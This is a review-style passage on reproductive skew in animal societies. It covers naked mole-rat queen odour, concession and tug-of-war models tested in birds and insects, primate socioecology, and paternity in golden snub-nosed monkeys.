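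Most non-breeding female naked mole-rats don't ovulate. In a fertile mammal, the brain releases a hormone that makes the pituitary gland release another, which activates the ovaries. In non-breeding females, this chain breaks near its start, and their ovaries look like those of animals before puberty. Non-breeding males produce fewer sperm, and many are defective. The condition is reversible in both sexes. If a female leaves the colony and lives alone or with a male, her ovaries soon become active.

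For decades, the leading explanation was stress. The queen shoves other animals, especially those that might replace her, and this could raise their stress hormones enough to block reproduction. Medger (2022), in *Stress in an underground empire*, defends a role for stress, citing field studies and evidence from other social mole-rats, but acknowledges that laboratory studies have found no difference in stress hormones between breeders and non-breeders. In reply, Edwards (2022), in *For the physiology of cooperative breeding, it's time to move beyond stress*, and Hart, Bennett and Voigt (2022), in *Social stress is unlikely to play a major role in reproductive suppression*, argue against the idea. The laboratory results favour the critics but are not conclusive, because comparing averages can miss stress that dominants inflict on only a few likely breeders at particular times, as *Elevated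 glucocorticoid concentrations during gestation predict reduced reproductive success* notes in a study of banded mongooses.

A different mechanism now has direct experimental support. Khallaf, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *A queen odour mediates reproductive suppression in a eusocial mammal*, identified a compound, isopropyl myristate, that is abundant in queens and almost absent in other adults. It evaporates slowly, so it can linger in the tunnels that the queen patrols. To test its effect, the researchers took non-breeding males and females out of their colonies and housed them in pairs for 18 weeks:

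| What the pair could smell | Pairs that produced a pregnancy |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the colony | 5 of 6 |
| Bedding from the home colony | 0 of 6 |
| Isopropyl myristate, added daily | 0 of 7 |

They then removed the queen from a colony and added the compound to its bedding every day. Removing a queen normally leads to fights, some fatal, but for 12 weeks the animals did not fight and no female became fertile. Prolactin, a hormone that suppresses fertility in nursing mothers, remained high. A week after the treatment stopped, high-ranking animals began to fight and one female died. Another soon became pregnant and took over as queen.

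The pair experiment is strong evidence that the odour can prevent breeding without shoving. It is less clear how much suppression in a natural colony depends on the odour. The queen-removal test used a single colony, and each daily dose stayed above a real queen's level for about five hours. Earlier researchers had also found that bedding from the home colony did not keep isolated animals infertile. Khallaf and colleagues suggest that this difference in results may reflect how the compound varies over the queen's reproductive cycle, and don't rule out a role for other signals or the queen's behaviour.

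If the odour works this way in nature, a queen can keep dozens of animals infertile with far less effort than a meerkat needs to evict a few rivals. But high-ranking animals avoid the odour, and in captivity some challenge the queen or even kill her.

### Suppression or self-restraint?

Benvenuto and Lorenzi argue, against the usual reading of such evidence, that a queen's odour more often acts as a signal to other females than as a means of controlling them. A female that detects a fertile, stronger rival may do best to postpone breeding and help her relatives until a breeding position opens. In their account, attacks, evictions and infanticide punish females that breed anyway, and other subordinates sometimes take part.

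The main argument against chemical control is that if a chemical made females infertile against their own interests, a female with a mutation that stopped her responding to it would have more young, and the mutation would spread. Dominants would then need new chemicals, and subordinates would evolve new resistance. A signal that benefits both sides should stay much the same for a long time and reliably reflect the dominant's fertility. Queen odours in ants, bees and wasps mostly fit this pattern.

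The mole-rat compound also fits this argument, at least in part. Its level peaks when the queen ovulates, and Khallaf and colleagues also found it in breeding females of all four species they tested in the related genus *Fukomys*. But the argument works only if a mutant female that ignored the signal could raise her young. If the queen would kill them, the mutant gains nothing by breeding, and restraint can persist even though it serves the queen far better than the subordinate.

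Self-restraint can also evolve without any threat. In Cant's 1998 model, a dominant first produces the number of young that would suit her best if she were alone, and a subordinate then decides how many to add. Each addition leaves less for the others. An unrelated subordinate ignores the harm to the dominant's young, but a relative loses part of her inclusive fitness when they die. Her best share of the brood is

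(1 − *r*)/(3 − *r*)

which is one third for strangers and one fifth for full sisters. If the dominant can anticipate the additions, she produces more young herself, and once relatedness exceeds about 0.41 the subordinate does best to add none.

In some species, incest avoidance also keeps subordinates from breeding. Damaraland mole-rat colonies have a single breeding female, as naked mole-rat colonies do, but Bennett and colleagues think that non-breeders hold back largely because the available mates are relatives, although their physiology also plays a part. Non-breeding males have normal hormone levels and sperm, unlike non-breeding male naked mole-rats. Very similar reproductive skew can therefore have different causes.

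The classic experiment removes the dominant to see whether subordinates start to breed, but it can't separate these explanations. As Benvenuto and Lorenzi point out, removal ends any manipulation but also creates a vacancy, and a subordinate that had been restraining itself should start to breed then too. A better test would leave the dominant in place and change one thing at a time. If subordinates begin to breed when an unrelated mate arrives, a lack of mates was holding them back. If they begin only when the dominant can no longer punish them, they were holding back because of the threat of punishment.

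For naked mole-rats, the decisive measurement is how well a female does if she breeds despite the queen. Khallaf and colleagues found that animals had less prolactin after a drug destroyed their sense of smell. In principle, researchers could use the same drug in an intact colony to see whether females that can't smell the queen become fertile, and what happens to their pups. If the pups survived and these females had more descendants than those that waited, the odour would be working against the subordinates' interests. If the queen killed the pups, holding back would be the subordinates' best choice, but only because of her threat.

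## Do real animal groups follow the models?

The concession model predicts that a dominant will take a larger share of the breeding when its subordinate is a closer relative, has worse prospects elsewhere or adds more to the group's output. In the simplest tug-of-war model, relatedness has little effect on the shares, and the subordinate's prospects elsewhere and contribution to output have none. The first field results favoured the concession model, but most later ones did not, at least when biologists compared groups within a single population.

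### The early support

When Reeve and colleagues published the tug-of-war model in 1998, they also tested it against the concession model with the available data on birds. They looked for populations, family types or closely related species that differed in how closely the potential breeders were related. Within species, they found the following:

| Species | Measure | Closer relatives | Distant relatives or strangers |
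|---|---|---|---|
| Common moorhen | Dominant female's share of eggs in a joint nest | 61% | 49% |
| Pukeko, females | Index of skew | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Pukeko, males | Index of skew | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| White-fronted bee-eater | Mated subordinates whose breeding the dominants disrupted | 56% | 0% |
| Galápagos mockingbird | Breeding events in which the dominant female bred | 90% | 48% |
| Seychelles warbler | Dominant female's share of eggs | 55% | Lower |

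All six comparisons matched the concession model's prediction. If relatedness made no difference, the chance of that would be 1 in 64, or .016. All five comparisons between species also matched, which would have a chance of 1 in 32, or .03. In groups with more than one female, for example, the dominant did all the breeding among Florida jays and 63% of it among Mexican jays, which live with less closely related birds.

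These probabilities are one-sided. Including equally consistent results in the opposite direction doubles them to .03 and .06, which puts the second above the usual .05 threshold. The pukeko, a New Zealand waterbird, also appears twice in the sample, once for each sex. The bee-eater figures measure interference by dominants, not the number of young each bird had. The pattern is suggestive, but the sample is small.

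Dwarf mongooses offered a more exact test. They live in groups of 3 to 18 in which a dominant pair does most of the breeding. Only 13% of subordinate females produce litters, and subordinate males father 24% of the young. The subordinates that breed are the ones least related to the dominants, and their share of reproduction is close to the staying incentive that the concession formula predicts. This numerical match is better evidence than a trend in the right direction, but it doesn't rule out Clutton-Brock's alternative, that some subordinates breed because they are harder to suppress.

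### Why families confuse the evidence

In many of these comparisons, the close relatives were parents and their grown offspring, while the other groups consisted of strangers. Both models predict high skew in such families, so these comparisons can't show which one is right.

Reeve and Keller's larger 1995 comparison has the same weakness. As Nonacs and Hager summarise it, 13 species of birds and mammals bred only in mother–daughter groups, and in all of them one individual did all the breeding. Two species bred only in groups of the same generation, and in both, group members shared the breeding. Seven species formed both kinds of group. In five of those, one individual did all the breeding in mother–daughter groups, but members of same-generation groups could share it.

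Reeve and colleagues recognised the problem and looked for cases that avoided it. The moorhens did not help, because every daughter that shared her mother's nest had mated with her own father. This inbreeding makes the daughter more closely related to her mother's young than the mother is to the daughter's, and the tug-of-war model then also predicts higher skew. Among pukeko, matings between siblings and between parents and offspring probably made relatedness roughly equal in both directions, which favours the concession model. But the population with closer relatives also had fewer chances to breed independently, so either difference could explain its higher skew.

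Two other cases are more convincing. Among bee-eaters, subordinates were more likely to breed when the dominant was less closely related to them, even when the comparison included only birds equally related to each other's young. Male lions share breeding more evenly with unrelated males than with brothers, who are also equally related to each other's young.

Ants also seemed to fit. Across the four species with suitable data, skew was higher where the queens in a nest were more closely related, without exception. But high skew could instead be what makes the queens related. If one queen lays nearly all the eggs and her daughters later return to the nest as queens, the next generation of queens will be sisters.

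### Paper wasps

Paper wasps of the genus *Polistes* seemed ideal for testing the models. In spring, several females often start a nest together and form a dominance order. Other females in the same population nest alone, so researchers can compare shared nests with solitary ones.

A genetic study of 24 nests of *Polistes fuscatus* gave the concession model its best result in insects. According to Reeve and Keller, skew was higher between full sisters than between cousins, and higher on larger nests. The subordinate's share also fell by a factor of seven between the early and late broods. The model can explain this fall because leaving is worth less late in the season, when a female that starts again has little time to raise workers before something kills her.

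Nonacs (2006), in *The rise and fall of transactional skew theory*, describes how later work undermined the evidence for the theory, including some of his own. In the early 1990s, Reeve and Nonacs removed eggs from *P. fuscatus* nests and found that subordinates became more aggressive after losing eggs that would have become breeding wasps. The subordinates seemed to be responding to a broken bargain. In 2004, Nonacs and others repeated the experiment with video recordings and genetic data. After they accounted for what each wasp was doing at the time, removing eggs had no significant effect on aggression. Handling the nest had made the wasps more active, and active wasps get into more encounters. Nonacs now regards the earlier conclusions about aggression as suspect.

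Other studies also found no link between aggression and breeding. When researchers kept removing eggs from nests of *Polistes dominula*, subordinates began to lay, but neither they nor the dominants became more aggressive. Dominants and other wasps ate the subordinates' eggs instead. If darts and lunges don't determine who breeds, experiments that used them to measure conflict over breeding provide little evidence for or against any of the models.

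The more serious problem was that unrelated wasps had skew as high as sisters did. Suppose a subordinate could do as well alone as the dominant could, so *x* is 1. The average *k* across seven populations of *P. dominula* was 3.32, so a stranger should need 1/3.32, or 30%, of the young to stay. A full sister should need none, because sisters in wasps are related by 0.75 and the extra 2.32 young are worth 1.74 to her, more than the 1 she could produce alone. Yet in one population where researchers measured both relatedness and breeding, the dominant had nearly all the young in every pair, including pairs of strangers.

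Whether this refutes the theory depends on how many young a subordinate can expect to produce later. Reeve and Keller had already argued that a good chance of inheriting the nest could explain why even strangers accept no share at first. Nonacs and Hager cite an estimate that unrelated wasps rarely gain enough by waiting to make it worthwhile. But Grinsted and Field cite earlier work that found that *P. dominula* subordinates produce more young of their own than females that nest alone. If that holds for strangers, they aren't making a mistake by joining. But the high skew would then not be evidence that dominants adjust shares to relatedness, since neither sisters nor strangers would need a share to stay.

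### An experiment on bees

Comparing existing nests can't establish causation. Langer, Hogendoorn and Keller (2004) therefore assembled groups of the Australian bee *Exoneura nigrescens* from females of varying relatedness, and manipulated the outside option (*x*) and group productivity (*k*). In Nonacs and Hager's account, skew was lower among closer relatives, the opposite of what the concession model predicts. Changing *x* or *k* had no significant effect. Groups of closer relatives were also more productive, as expected if relatives waste less on competing.

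This is the clearest experimental support for a tug-of-war. The result for outside options is less decisive than it seemed in 2004, because Cant and Johnstone later showed that an outside option can matter in a tug-of-war when the threat to use it is credible. A study of a second species, *Exoneura robusta*, also gave a mixed result, since skew fell as relatedness rose in new nests but not in reused ones.

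### Counting the tests

By 2011 there were enough studies for Nonacs and Hager to review the whole record. They set aside comparisons between populations and counted how often skew was significantly correlated with the quantities in the models:

| Quantity compared with skew | Correlations | Not significant |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | 27 | 21 |
| Competitive advantage, including aggression | 18 | 13 |
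| Outside option or group productivity | 18 | 15 |

Of the 45 correlations in the first two rows, 11 were significant, seven of them negative and four positive. Chance alone would produce about two significant results, so some of these relationships are probably real, but they show no consistent pattern.

Neither main model explains the whole table. If dominants concede shares, competitive ability should not matter, which fits the second row. But outside options and productivity should matter, and the third row contradicts that. The tug-of-war model predicts that only competitive ability matters, so it fits the third row but not the second. Nonacs and Hager conclude that animals in most species do not continually monitor these quantities and adjust their shares to match.

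The strictest test asks whether subordinates get at least as much from the group as they would by leaving, since every version of the theory requires this. Only four studies had estimated both sides. Moorhens passed. In the other three, subordinates often received less than the predicted minimum:

- **Acorn woodpeckers:** Some females would apparently have done better to leave.
- **The carpenter bee *Xylocopa pubescens*:** Subordinates had too small a share, but they may have been waiting to inherit the nest.
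- **Five species of wasps:** Joining made sense for full sisters but not for cousins or strangers.

Nonacs and Hager reject the entire theory for these species based on these results. That conclusion seems too strong for the carpenter bees. Reeve and Keller point out that young subordinates often replace the dominant later, which the original calculation left out. The same doubt applies to at least some of the wasps.

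### Better predictions between populations

The theory did much better when researchers compared whole populations or species. A 2009 analysis by Koenig and colleagues covered 15 bird populations in which females breed together and 15 in which males do. Skew rose with relatedness, and several other patterns, including the effect of ecological constraints, fitted transactional models.

In the ant *Leptothorax acervorum*, queens share breeding more evenly in populations where they are less closely related, as predicted. The prediction fails within populations, where skew varies little and does not respond to changes in the environment. Nonacs and Hager report that this pattern points to fixed genetic differences between populations. Selection could have favoured a different level of sharing in each population without giving queens the ability to adjust it.

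Comparisons between populations can mislead too, because several conditions usually change at once. After a severe drought, groups of white-winged choughs, an Australian bird, contained less closely related members, and skew fell. This fits the change in relatedness, but the drought also made independent breeding harder, which should have raised skew. A researcher who measured only relatedness would have concluded that the prediction succeeded, while one who measured only the difficulty of independent breeding would have concluded that it failed.

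### The defence

Supporters of the theory argued that many tests had used the wrong version of it. The dispute over the wasp *Polistes bellicosus* is typical. A 1998 study found that skew was higher in larger groups and either fell with relatedness or was unrelated to it, and the study rejected the concession model. Reeve and Keller replied that most of these groups were probably saturated, meaning already so large that another member would not be worth admitting. In such groups, the staying incentive can be insensitive to relatedness. They noted that 79% of *P. bellicosus* groups had more than two founding females, compared with 40% in *P. fuscatus*, and that aggression was low, as the saturated model predicts.

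They also proposed testing the prediction that removing some of the founding females makes the rest more aggressive. In 2008, Tibbetts and Reeve found this effect in *P. dominula*. Nonacs and Hager object that the removals also made the wasps more active and that the analysis did not account for this, the same flaw that invalidated the egg experiments.

Reeve and Keller reported evidence against the view they favored. In three ant species with several queens per nest, skew either had no relationship with relatedness or fell as relatedness rose, which sharply contradicted the original concession model. They suggested that the bidding game might apply instead, since it predicts low skew regardless of relatedness. They advised testing each model's whole set of predictions, because a single correlation could fit several models.

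Reeve and Shen's 2006 model went further and predicted that most of the missing correlations would not be found. Skew in the model depends only on what each animal could produce alone (its outside option), and relatedness, competitive ability and group productivity have no effect. This holds only if both animals end up with exactly what they would have had apart, and later papers, including one by Cant and Johnstone, argued that this is unlikely to be common. Nonacs also rejects the assumption that an animal with nothing to gain from a group will always choose to join it. Reeve and Shen still made the outside option central to their 2013 defence of the theory.

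Two later tests reached opposite conclusions. *Using social parasitism to test reproductive skew models in a primitively eusocial wasp* (Green, Cant and Field, 2014) studied *P. dominula* nests in which a parasitic wasp of another species had replaced the dominant. The takeover changes both the subordinates' relatedness to the dominant and the balance of power. The difference in skew between these nests and ordinary ones fitted the tug-of-war model. *Reproductive concessions between related and unrelated members promote eusociality in bees* (Andrade and colleagues, 2016) reported concessions in the orchid bee *Euglossa melanotricha*. There may be no single model that fits all small insect societies.

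### Were the missing effects really missing?

A correlation can fail to reach significance because there is no effect or because the sample is too small to detect one. Counting results, as Nonacs and Hager did, can't distinguish between these. Olivier therefore also looked at effect sizes in a 2023 doctoral thesis at Exeter, *Individual differences and variation in the reproductive strategies of cooperative breeders*.

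Most of the 45 results on relatedness in the thesis again showed no association with skew. But in the 16 studies that gave enough information to calculate an effect size, skew rose with relatedness on average. The mean effect size was 0.53, where 0.5 conventionally counts as medium. It fell to 0.38 without the most extreme results but remained statistically significant. Even the ten studies that had reported no significant association averaged 0.41.

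This weakens the claim that relatedness doesn't matter within populations. It doesn't clearly favor the concession model, because the basic tug-of-war model also allows skew to rise slightly with relatedness, and families of parents and offspring raise the average under either model. The 16 studies may also differ from those that reported too little to be included.

In the thesis, 67.5% of results matched the tug-of-war model, 26% the concession model and 18.2% the restraint model, with some matching more than one. The first figure is weaker support than it appears, because the tug-of-war model predicts no association for several of the quantities, so any study of them that was too small to find an effect counts as a match.

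Olivier found only nine results on outside options, split about evenly between positive, negative and no association with skew. The pattern for competitive advantage is firmer. In vertebrates, skew was mostly higher where the dominant had a greater advantage over the subordinate, while most insect studies found no relationship. A subordinate's ability to resist may matter more in birds, mammals and fish than in wasps and bees, or physical size may be a poor measure of competitive ability in insects.

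### Why might animals ignore the terms of the bargain?

The simplest explanation is that the animals can't tell who their relatives are. This may be true of some species, but not obviously of paper wasps. Their chemical signatures vary enough to identify kin, and they can recognise individuals and remember their rank. Even so, Nonacs found no convincing evidence that the wasps favour closer kin when rearing young.

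Nonacs suggests that subordinates gain too little from bargaining for it to evolve. Nonacs compared two imaginary types of subordinate. The first follows a simple rule: she joins a dominant that seems to be a full sister and lays no eggs, but otherwise nests alone. The second also joins apparent strangers, but only for the minimum staying incentive. Both types misjudge relatedness 5% of the time. If *k* is 3.32 and half of the dominants they meet are sisters, the bargainer's inclusive fitness is 1.73 and the rule-follower's is 1.70. In all the cases Nonacs tried, the rule-follower was never more than 3% worse off. If keeping track of kinship and shares reduced fitness even slightly, that could therefore prevent bargaining from evolving.

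The 3% limit depends on who gets the benefit of cooperation. A stranger that receives only the minimum does no better than it would alone, so the bargainer gains nothing from real strangers. Its whole advantage comes from sisters that it mistakes for strangers and that therefore let it do some of the breeding. If bargainers got half of the young, they would do about 20% better than rule-followers in the example above. The 3% limit is therefore a good argument only against bargaining for the bare minimum.

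Some of the models' apparent failures arise because subordinates are waiting in a queue to inherit the breeding position. Some inherit and others die first, so researchers need to average over many lifetimes. Unrelated wasps tend to be near the top of the dominance order, where they have the best chance of inheriting. This fits the logic of the models well, since an unrelated wasp at the end of a long queue would have little reason to stay.

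In some species, the two animals in the model may not control the outcome. In the ant *Formica fusca*, workers appear to determine how breeding is divided among the queens. In some birds and mammals, females' choice of mates may matter more than anything the males do to each other.

Some problems would remain even with more suitable species. No one can observe what a subordinate that stayed would have produced if it had left. Researchers use the average for solitary breeders, but animals that leave may be stronger or have found better territories than those that stay. Researchers who try to change *x* or *k* in an experiment can rarely tell how much either changed for a particular animal. The models also depend on group output relative to solitary output, so a good season that doubles both should have no effect on skew.

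The theory's flexibility makes this worse. It has concession, restraint, tug-of-war, saturated and bidding versions, and almost any correlation fits one of them. Nonacs calls it "slightly disturbing" that the best-supported version tends to be the one that makes the fewest specific predictions. Olivier links a subordinate's usefulness to its outside option, which can reverse some of the predictions. The link may well be realistic, but it makes a correlation hard to interpret unless researchers have measured the link too.

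### What the theory can still predict

The models predict whether groups form more reliably than how they divide breeding. They correctly predicted whether females would nest together in 10 of 11 wasp populations, though they could not explain why some groups included distant relatives. This prediction rests on the condition that two animals must produce more together than apart, which can be applied without knowing who controls how breeding is divided.

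The models are also useful for comparing populations or species that have lived under different conditions for many generations, as long as the comparison covers relatedness, outside options and productivity together. But they poorly predict how a particular dominant will respond if one subordinate's prospects improve. A species may have evolved to share more where leaving is easy, yet its dominants may be unable to notice when leaving becomes easier.

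## Why are some primate societies tolerant and others despotic?

Comparing monkeys and apes can test whether the same conditions explain differences between whole species. Among rhesus macaques, dominants attack severely and subordinates rarely fight back. Among Tonkean macaques, which belong to the same genus, fights are mild and subordinates often fight back. Females of one Costa Rican squirrel monkey species have no detectable hierarchy.

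The main explanation for these differences is the socioecological model, which developed separately from skew theory. It deals mostly with competition for food among females, because how well a female eats affects how many young she raises. "Despotic" therefore refers here more to rank and access to food than to how breeding is shared.

### From food to hierarchy

Richard Wrangham published the first version in 1980, arguing that females stay with relatives because groups of allies can win good feeding sites from other groups. Carel van Schaik revised it in 1989. In his version, females live in groups mainly because of predators, and competition for food then shapes how they treat one another. Sterck, Watts and van Schaik (1997), in *The evolution of female social relationships in nonhuman primates*, set out the steps:

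1. Predators make life alone dangerous for most primates that are active by day, so females live in groups.
2. Group members compete for food. If it is thinly scattered, or grows in patches large enough for everyone, each female eats what she reaches first and gains little by fighting. Biologists call this scramble competition. If it grows in rich patches too small for the whole group, some females can keep others out, which is contest competition.
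3. Where contests within the group matter, females form a clear ranking and support their relatives in fights, so members of a family hold neighbouring ranks. A female who left would lose her allies, so females stay in the group where they were born.
4. Where groups also fight each other over food, high-ranking females need low-ranking ones to join in. They risk losing that support if they take too much, so they should be more tolerant.

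Combining the two kinds of contest gives four types of society:

| Contests within the group | Contests between groups | Do females stay? | Predicted hierarchy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | No | None, or unclear | Mountain gorilla |
| Weak | Strong | Yes | None, or unclear | Patas monkey |
| Strong | Weak | Yes | Strict, ranked by family | Long-tailed macaque |
| Strong | Strong | Yes | Ranked by family, but tolerant | Crested macaque |

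Sterck and colleagues call the first two types egalitarian and reserve "tolerant" for the last. Females in a tolerant society have ranks, but their fights are less severe, subordinates threaten dominants more often, and opponents make up more often afterwards.

### Leaving, resisting and being needed

Predators make it dangerous for a female to leave her group and live alone, which weakens her outside option. She can avoid most of that danger by moving straight into another group, so Sterck and colleagues think the main obstacles to leaving are social. She would lose her allies, and the females in the new group would probably resist her. Both obstacles are greater where contests over food are common.

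Here the hierarchy itself lowers the outside option, which skew models usually treat as a feature of the environment. Females who can't leave alone have to wait until the group is large enough to split, then leave with their relatives. In the meantime, the group can grow beyond its best size, which makes contests more intense and leaving even harder.

The distribution of food affects whether subordinates need to resist. A dominant female gains almost nothing by chasing another female away from one small bush if there are hundreds like it. Where food is worth defending, a subordinate's ability to resist depends largely on her allies. But high-ranking females have allies too, and alliances within families tend to keep the ranking as it is. Human foragers often use alliances to restrain would-be bosses instead.

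Conflict between groups determines whether dominants need their subordinates. A low-ranking female monkey can stay in her group but hang back when it fights its neighbours, just as the subordinate in Bowles and Hammerstein's model can stay but do less for the group. The basic concession model leaves out this option. Hanging back also creates a problem for the group, since every female benefits if the others do the fighting. Sterck and colleagues suggest that living with relatives helps to solve it.

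### Squirrel monkeys in three countries

*Competitive regimes and female bonding in two species of squirrel monkeys* (Mitchell, Boinski and van Schaik, 1991) is the best-known test. Both species live in large groups and face intense predation, but their food differs. The monkeys in Peru feed in fairly large fruit trees, while those in Costa Rica mainly use wide stands of small trees with tiny crops. Contests over food were more than 70 times as common in Peru. Peruvian females had a hierarchy and stayed in the group where they were born. Costa Rican females had no hierarchy and left their birth group.

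Competition between groups was very low in both places, so it cannot easily explain the difference, and neither can predation. The species are also closely related, which limits how much their ancestry could explain. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of food about as well as an observational study can, but it covers only two species.

Boinski, Sughrue and colleagues (2002), in *An expanded test of the ecological model of primate social evolution*, studied a third species, squirrel monkeys in Suriname, whose females fought over fruit often and sometimes viciously. The model seems to predict strong alliances there, but females rarely formed them, and probably more than 10% of the females left each year.

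Boinski and colleagues argue that the exception supports the model's logic. The fruit patches in Suriname were small, dense and rewarding, and the strongest female could defend one by herself. An ally who helped her win it would get nothing, so alliances would not last. It is plausible that fierce competition should produce alliances only if the winners can share the food, but this condition was added after the result. With it, the model allows either strong or weak alliances where contests are common, so a fair test would have to measure the patches first and predict the alliances from them.

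Baboons show a similar contrast. Females on an East African savannah, where some food grows in concentrated patches, had clear ranks and formed alliances. On a mountain grassland with scattered food, females spread out so widely that they rarely interacted, and they had no clear hierarchy. Sterck and colleagues report that females displaced one another from food 61 times as often per head on the savannah. However, the sites differed in more than food. The mountain site had no predators, so the baboons there could spread out more safely.

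When researchers gave clumped food to female hamadryas baboons, which normally lack strong dominance relations, the females formed a linear ranking. But subordinates still attacked dominants fairly often, and the females developed no formal signals of submission. Captive primates tend to keep the social style of their species. A change in how food is distributed can apparently alter behaviour quickly, but only within limits.

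### When leaving becomes harder

Some cases that fit the model badly suggest that females' ability to leave their group matters more than its first versions allowed. In areas that people have heavily disturbed, female Hanuman langurs (Asian monkeys that eat mostly leaves) form linear hierarchies, and rank strongly affects how well they breed. Yet they don't form the family alliances that the model predicts. Sterck and colleagues think that people, by removing predators and breaking up the habitat, have produced unusually large groups and made it too difficult for females to move between them. Mantled howler monkeys in Costa Rica may have changed for the same reason. Females there evict one another, and newcomers can join a group only with a male's help.

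This fits the idea that dominants can take more when subordinates have nowhere to go. The evidence would be stronger if anyone had followed the same populations before and after the disturbance. Attributing exceptions to recent disturbance also makes the model harder to refute. Sterck and colleagues acknowledge that a model that explained these cases without this assumption would be better.

### How despotic are despotic monkeys?

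Even in a strict primate hierarchy, most females breed. Among long-tailed macaques, females in the upper part of the hierarchy had a 21% higher birth rate than those in the lower part, and 22% more young per female survived to be yearlings. Among Thomas langurs, which have no formal hierarchy, the differences were about 2% in either direction. These differences are far smaller than those in meerkats.

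The exceptions are marmosets and tamarins, small South American monkeys whose infants grow quickly and need several adults to care for them. Subordinate females have few chances to breed elsewhere, and leaving is risky. Dominants usually suppress subordinates' breeding completely and may kill any infants the subordinates have. Skew theory would predict this when subordinates have poor prospects elsewhere and their help is valuable.

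Needing subordinates' help therefore seems to make dominants more tolerant in some primates and less tolerant in others. A dominant macaque who needs others to fight has a reason to leave them enough food to make fighting worthwhile. A dominant marmoset needs help caring for her infants, and a subordinate's infants would compete for that care, so she has a reason to stop subordinates from breeding.

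### Do outside enemies make dominants tolerant?

There is little evidence that conflict between groups leads to tolerance. Crested macaques on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi are tolerant, and their groups compete during lean seasons. But when Sterck and colleagues reviewed the evidence, no one had compared the strength of competition between groups with that of competition within them in any tolerant species.

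Other mammals give mixed results. Female lions defend territories together, nurse one another's cubs and have no dominance hierarchy, which fits the prediction. Lions are also dangerous to fight, so weaker females may get their share of a carcass because they can injure a stronger one rather than because she needs them. Female spotted hyenas also fight together against rival clans, but they have a strict hierarchy and show no sign of unusual tolerance.

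Strauss and Shizuka describe an argument for the opposite prediction. If unequal groups fight better, or more willingly, success in war could increase inequality within groups. The effect would be stronger if the animals that gain most from a conflict can also start it, as in people and banded mongooses. The two arguments make different assumptions about who controls the fighting. Dominants have to be tolerant if subordinates can stay out of a fight, but not if the dominants can draw everyone into it.

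Wrangham's original version, in which competition between groups was the main reason for living with relatives, also implies that females in larger groups should have more young, at least up to some size, because larger groups win that competition. But in many of the populations that should fit this version, females in larger groups have fewer young.

### Macaques: food or ancestry?

Macaque societies are the hardest to explain by present food supplies. Bernard Thierry sorted macaque species into four grades of social style, and *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies* describes the two extremes. In grade 1, which includes rhesus and Japanese macaques, hierarchies are steep, family ties matter a great deal, and subordinates rarely show aggression. In grade 4, which includes Tonkean and moor macaques, aggression is mild and comes from both dominants and subordinates, and family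 ties matter less.

*Social Tolerance in Wild Female Crested Macaques* found mild conflicts, frequent retaliation and frequent reconciliation in a grade 4 species living under entirely natural conditions, so tolerance in these species is not a product of captivity and regular feeding.

Thierry, Iwaniuk and Pellis, in *The influence of phylogeny on the social behaviour of macaques*, mapped social style and 22 individual traits onto family trees of 16 species. Closely related species had more similar social styles than chance would explain. Seven of the 22 traits showed the same pattern. So a macaque's ancestry helps to predict how strict its hierarchy will be, even though the genus is more widespread than any other nonhuman primate genus and lives in very different habitats.

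One possible reason is that the traits depend on one another. If dominants bite hard, retaliation is dangerous, so subordinates submit. If they always submit, their relatives' support matters more. A species might then be unable to change one trait without changing several. *Where do we stand with the covariation framework in primate societies?* (Thierry, 2022) presents the study of these links as a complement to research on ecology, because the links restrict how social behaviour can respond to the environment. An earlier article, *Identifying constraints in the evolution of primate societies*, called the predictive value of socioecological models "quite low".

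Ecology may still matter even if ancestry has an effect. Related species may resemble each other because their common ancestor adapted to conditions that have since disappeared. Both explanations can also fit the same animals. The crested and Tonkean macaques of Sulawesi are close relatives on a single island, so their tolerance could come from a shared ancestor, from conflict between groups, or from both. Still, the macaque results weaken the claim that one could predict a species' hierarchy from the food in its forest today.

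The grades also predict behavior less well than their names suggest. In *Dominance style only partially predicts differences in neophobia and social tolerance*, researchers gave food to four wild groups, each of a different macaque species, and found more tolerance over the food in the more despotic species. With only one group per species, the result may reflect peculiarities of those groups, but a steep hierarchy evidently doesn't always keep subordinates away from food.

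Ancestry does not completely determine behaviour either. Strauss and Shizuka cite a population of olive baboons in Kenya that became more tolerant after many of its members died, and stayed that way for a long time. The dead may have included the animals that competed hardest for status. The baboons' ancestry had not changed, so losing a few aggressive individuals may sometimes be enough to change a society.

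### The wider criticism

Clutton-Brock and Janson (2012), in *Primate socioecology at the crossroads*, extended the criticism to primates in general. They accept that competition for food can limit the size of female groups. But they argue that differences in how females treat one another, whether they stay in the group they were born in, and how closely related they are depend more on life history, reproductive strategy and ancestry than on food. They recommend explaining each of these features separately rather than attributing them all to one cause.

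*Rates of agonism among female primates* (Wheeler, Scarry and Koenig, 2013) tested one common version of the model by comparing 44 groups from 23 species. After accounting for ancestry, it found no tendency for fruit-eaters to fight more than leaf-eaters, although many researchers had assumed they would because fruit grows in patches worth defending. Females fought or displaced one another more often in larger groups, and probably also in ground-living species. Group size explained at most about a third of the variation.

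This result counts more against using diet as a proxy for food distribution than against the model itself, which concerns the size and spacing of food patches relative to the group. A tree with room for five monkeys is worth fighting over only if the group has six or more. Wheeler and colleagues also point out that subordinates may avoid food they expect to lose. A group with few fights can therefore be very unequal, and counting fights may miss the strictest hierarchies.

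### Which males father the young?

Males compete mainly for mates, and skew in breeding is easier to study among them. Nobuyuki Kutsukake and Charles Nunn's comparison of 31 primate species is poor evidence that having more males in a group is enough to weaken a dominant male's control. It seemed to show that skew falls as the number of males rises, perhaps because one male can't guard every female against many rivals, but that result disappeared in Ross and colleagues' reanalysis.

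Genetic tests in golden snub-nosed monkeys show how far a male's apparent control over mating can differ from his reproductive success. In the mountains of central China, these monkeys live in bands of several units, each with one leader male and usually several females. Other males live in a separate group nearby. Each leader seems to have sole access to the females in his unit.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Alpha*, followed one band for 15 years and identified the fathers of 120 young:

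| Father at the time of conception | Young | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Leader of the mother's own unit | 46 | 38% |
| Leader of another unit | 43 | 36% |
| Male from the all-male group | 31 | 26% |

Breeding was still very unequal. Of the 40 males that led a unit at some point, four fathered about half of all the young and ten fathered none. But those four had more young with females from other units (36) than with females from their own (27). High-ranking leaders fathered more young in their own units, apparently because those units had more females. Their rank did not reduce the number of young that other males fathered in those units.

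Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern largely to female choice, because females begin most of the courtship and earlier observers described matings outside the unit as furtive. Mating with several males may also protect a female's infant, since a male is less likely to kill young that could be his own. However, leaders rarely fight over females, and they also father young in one another's units. Part of the explanation may be that leaders gain too little from guarding females for it to be worth the effort.

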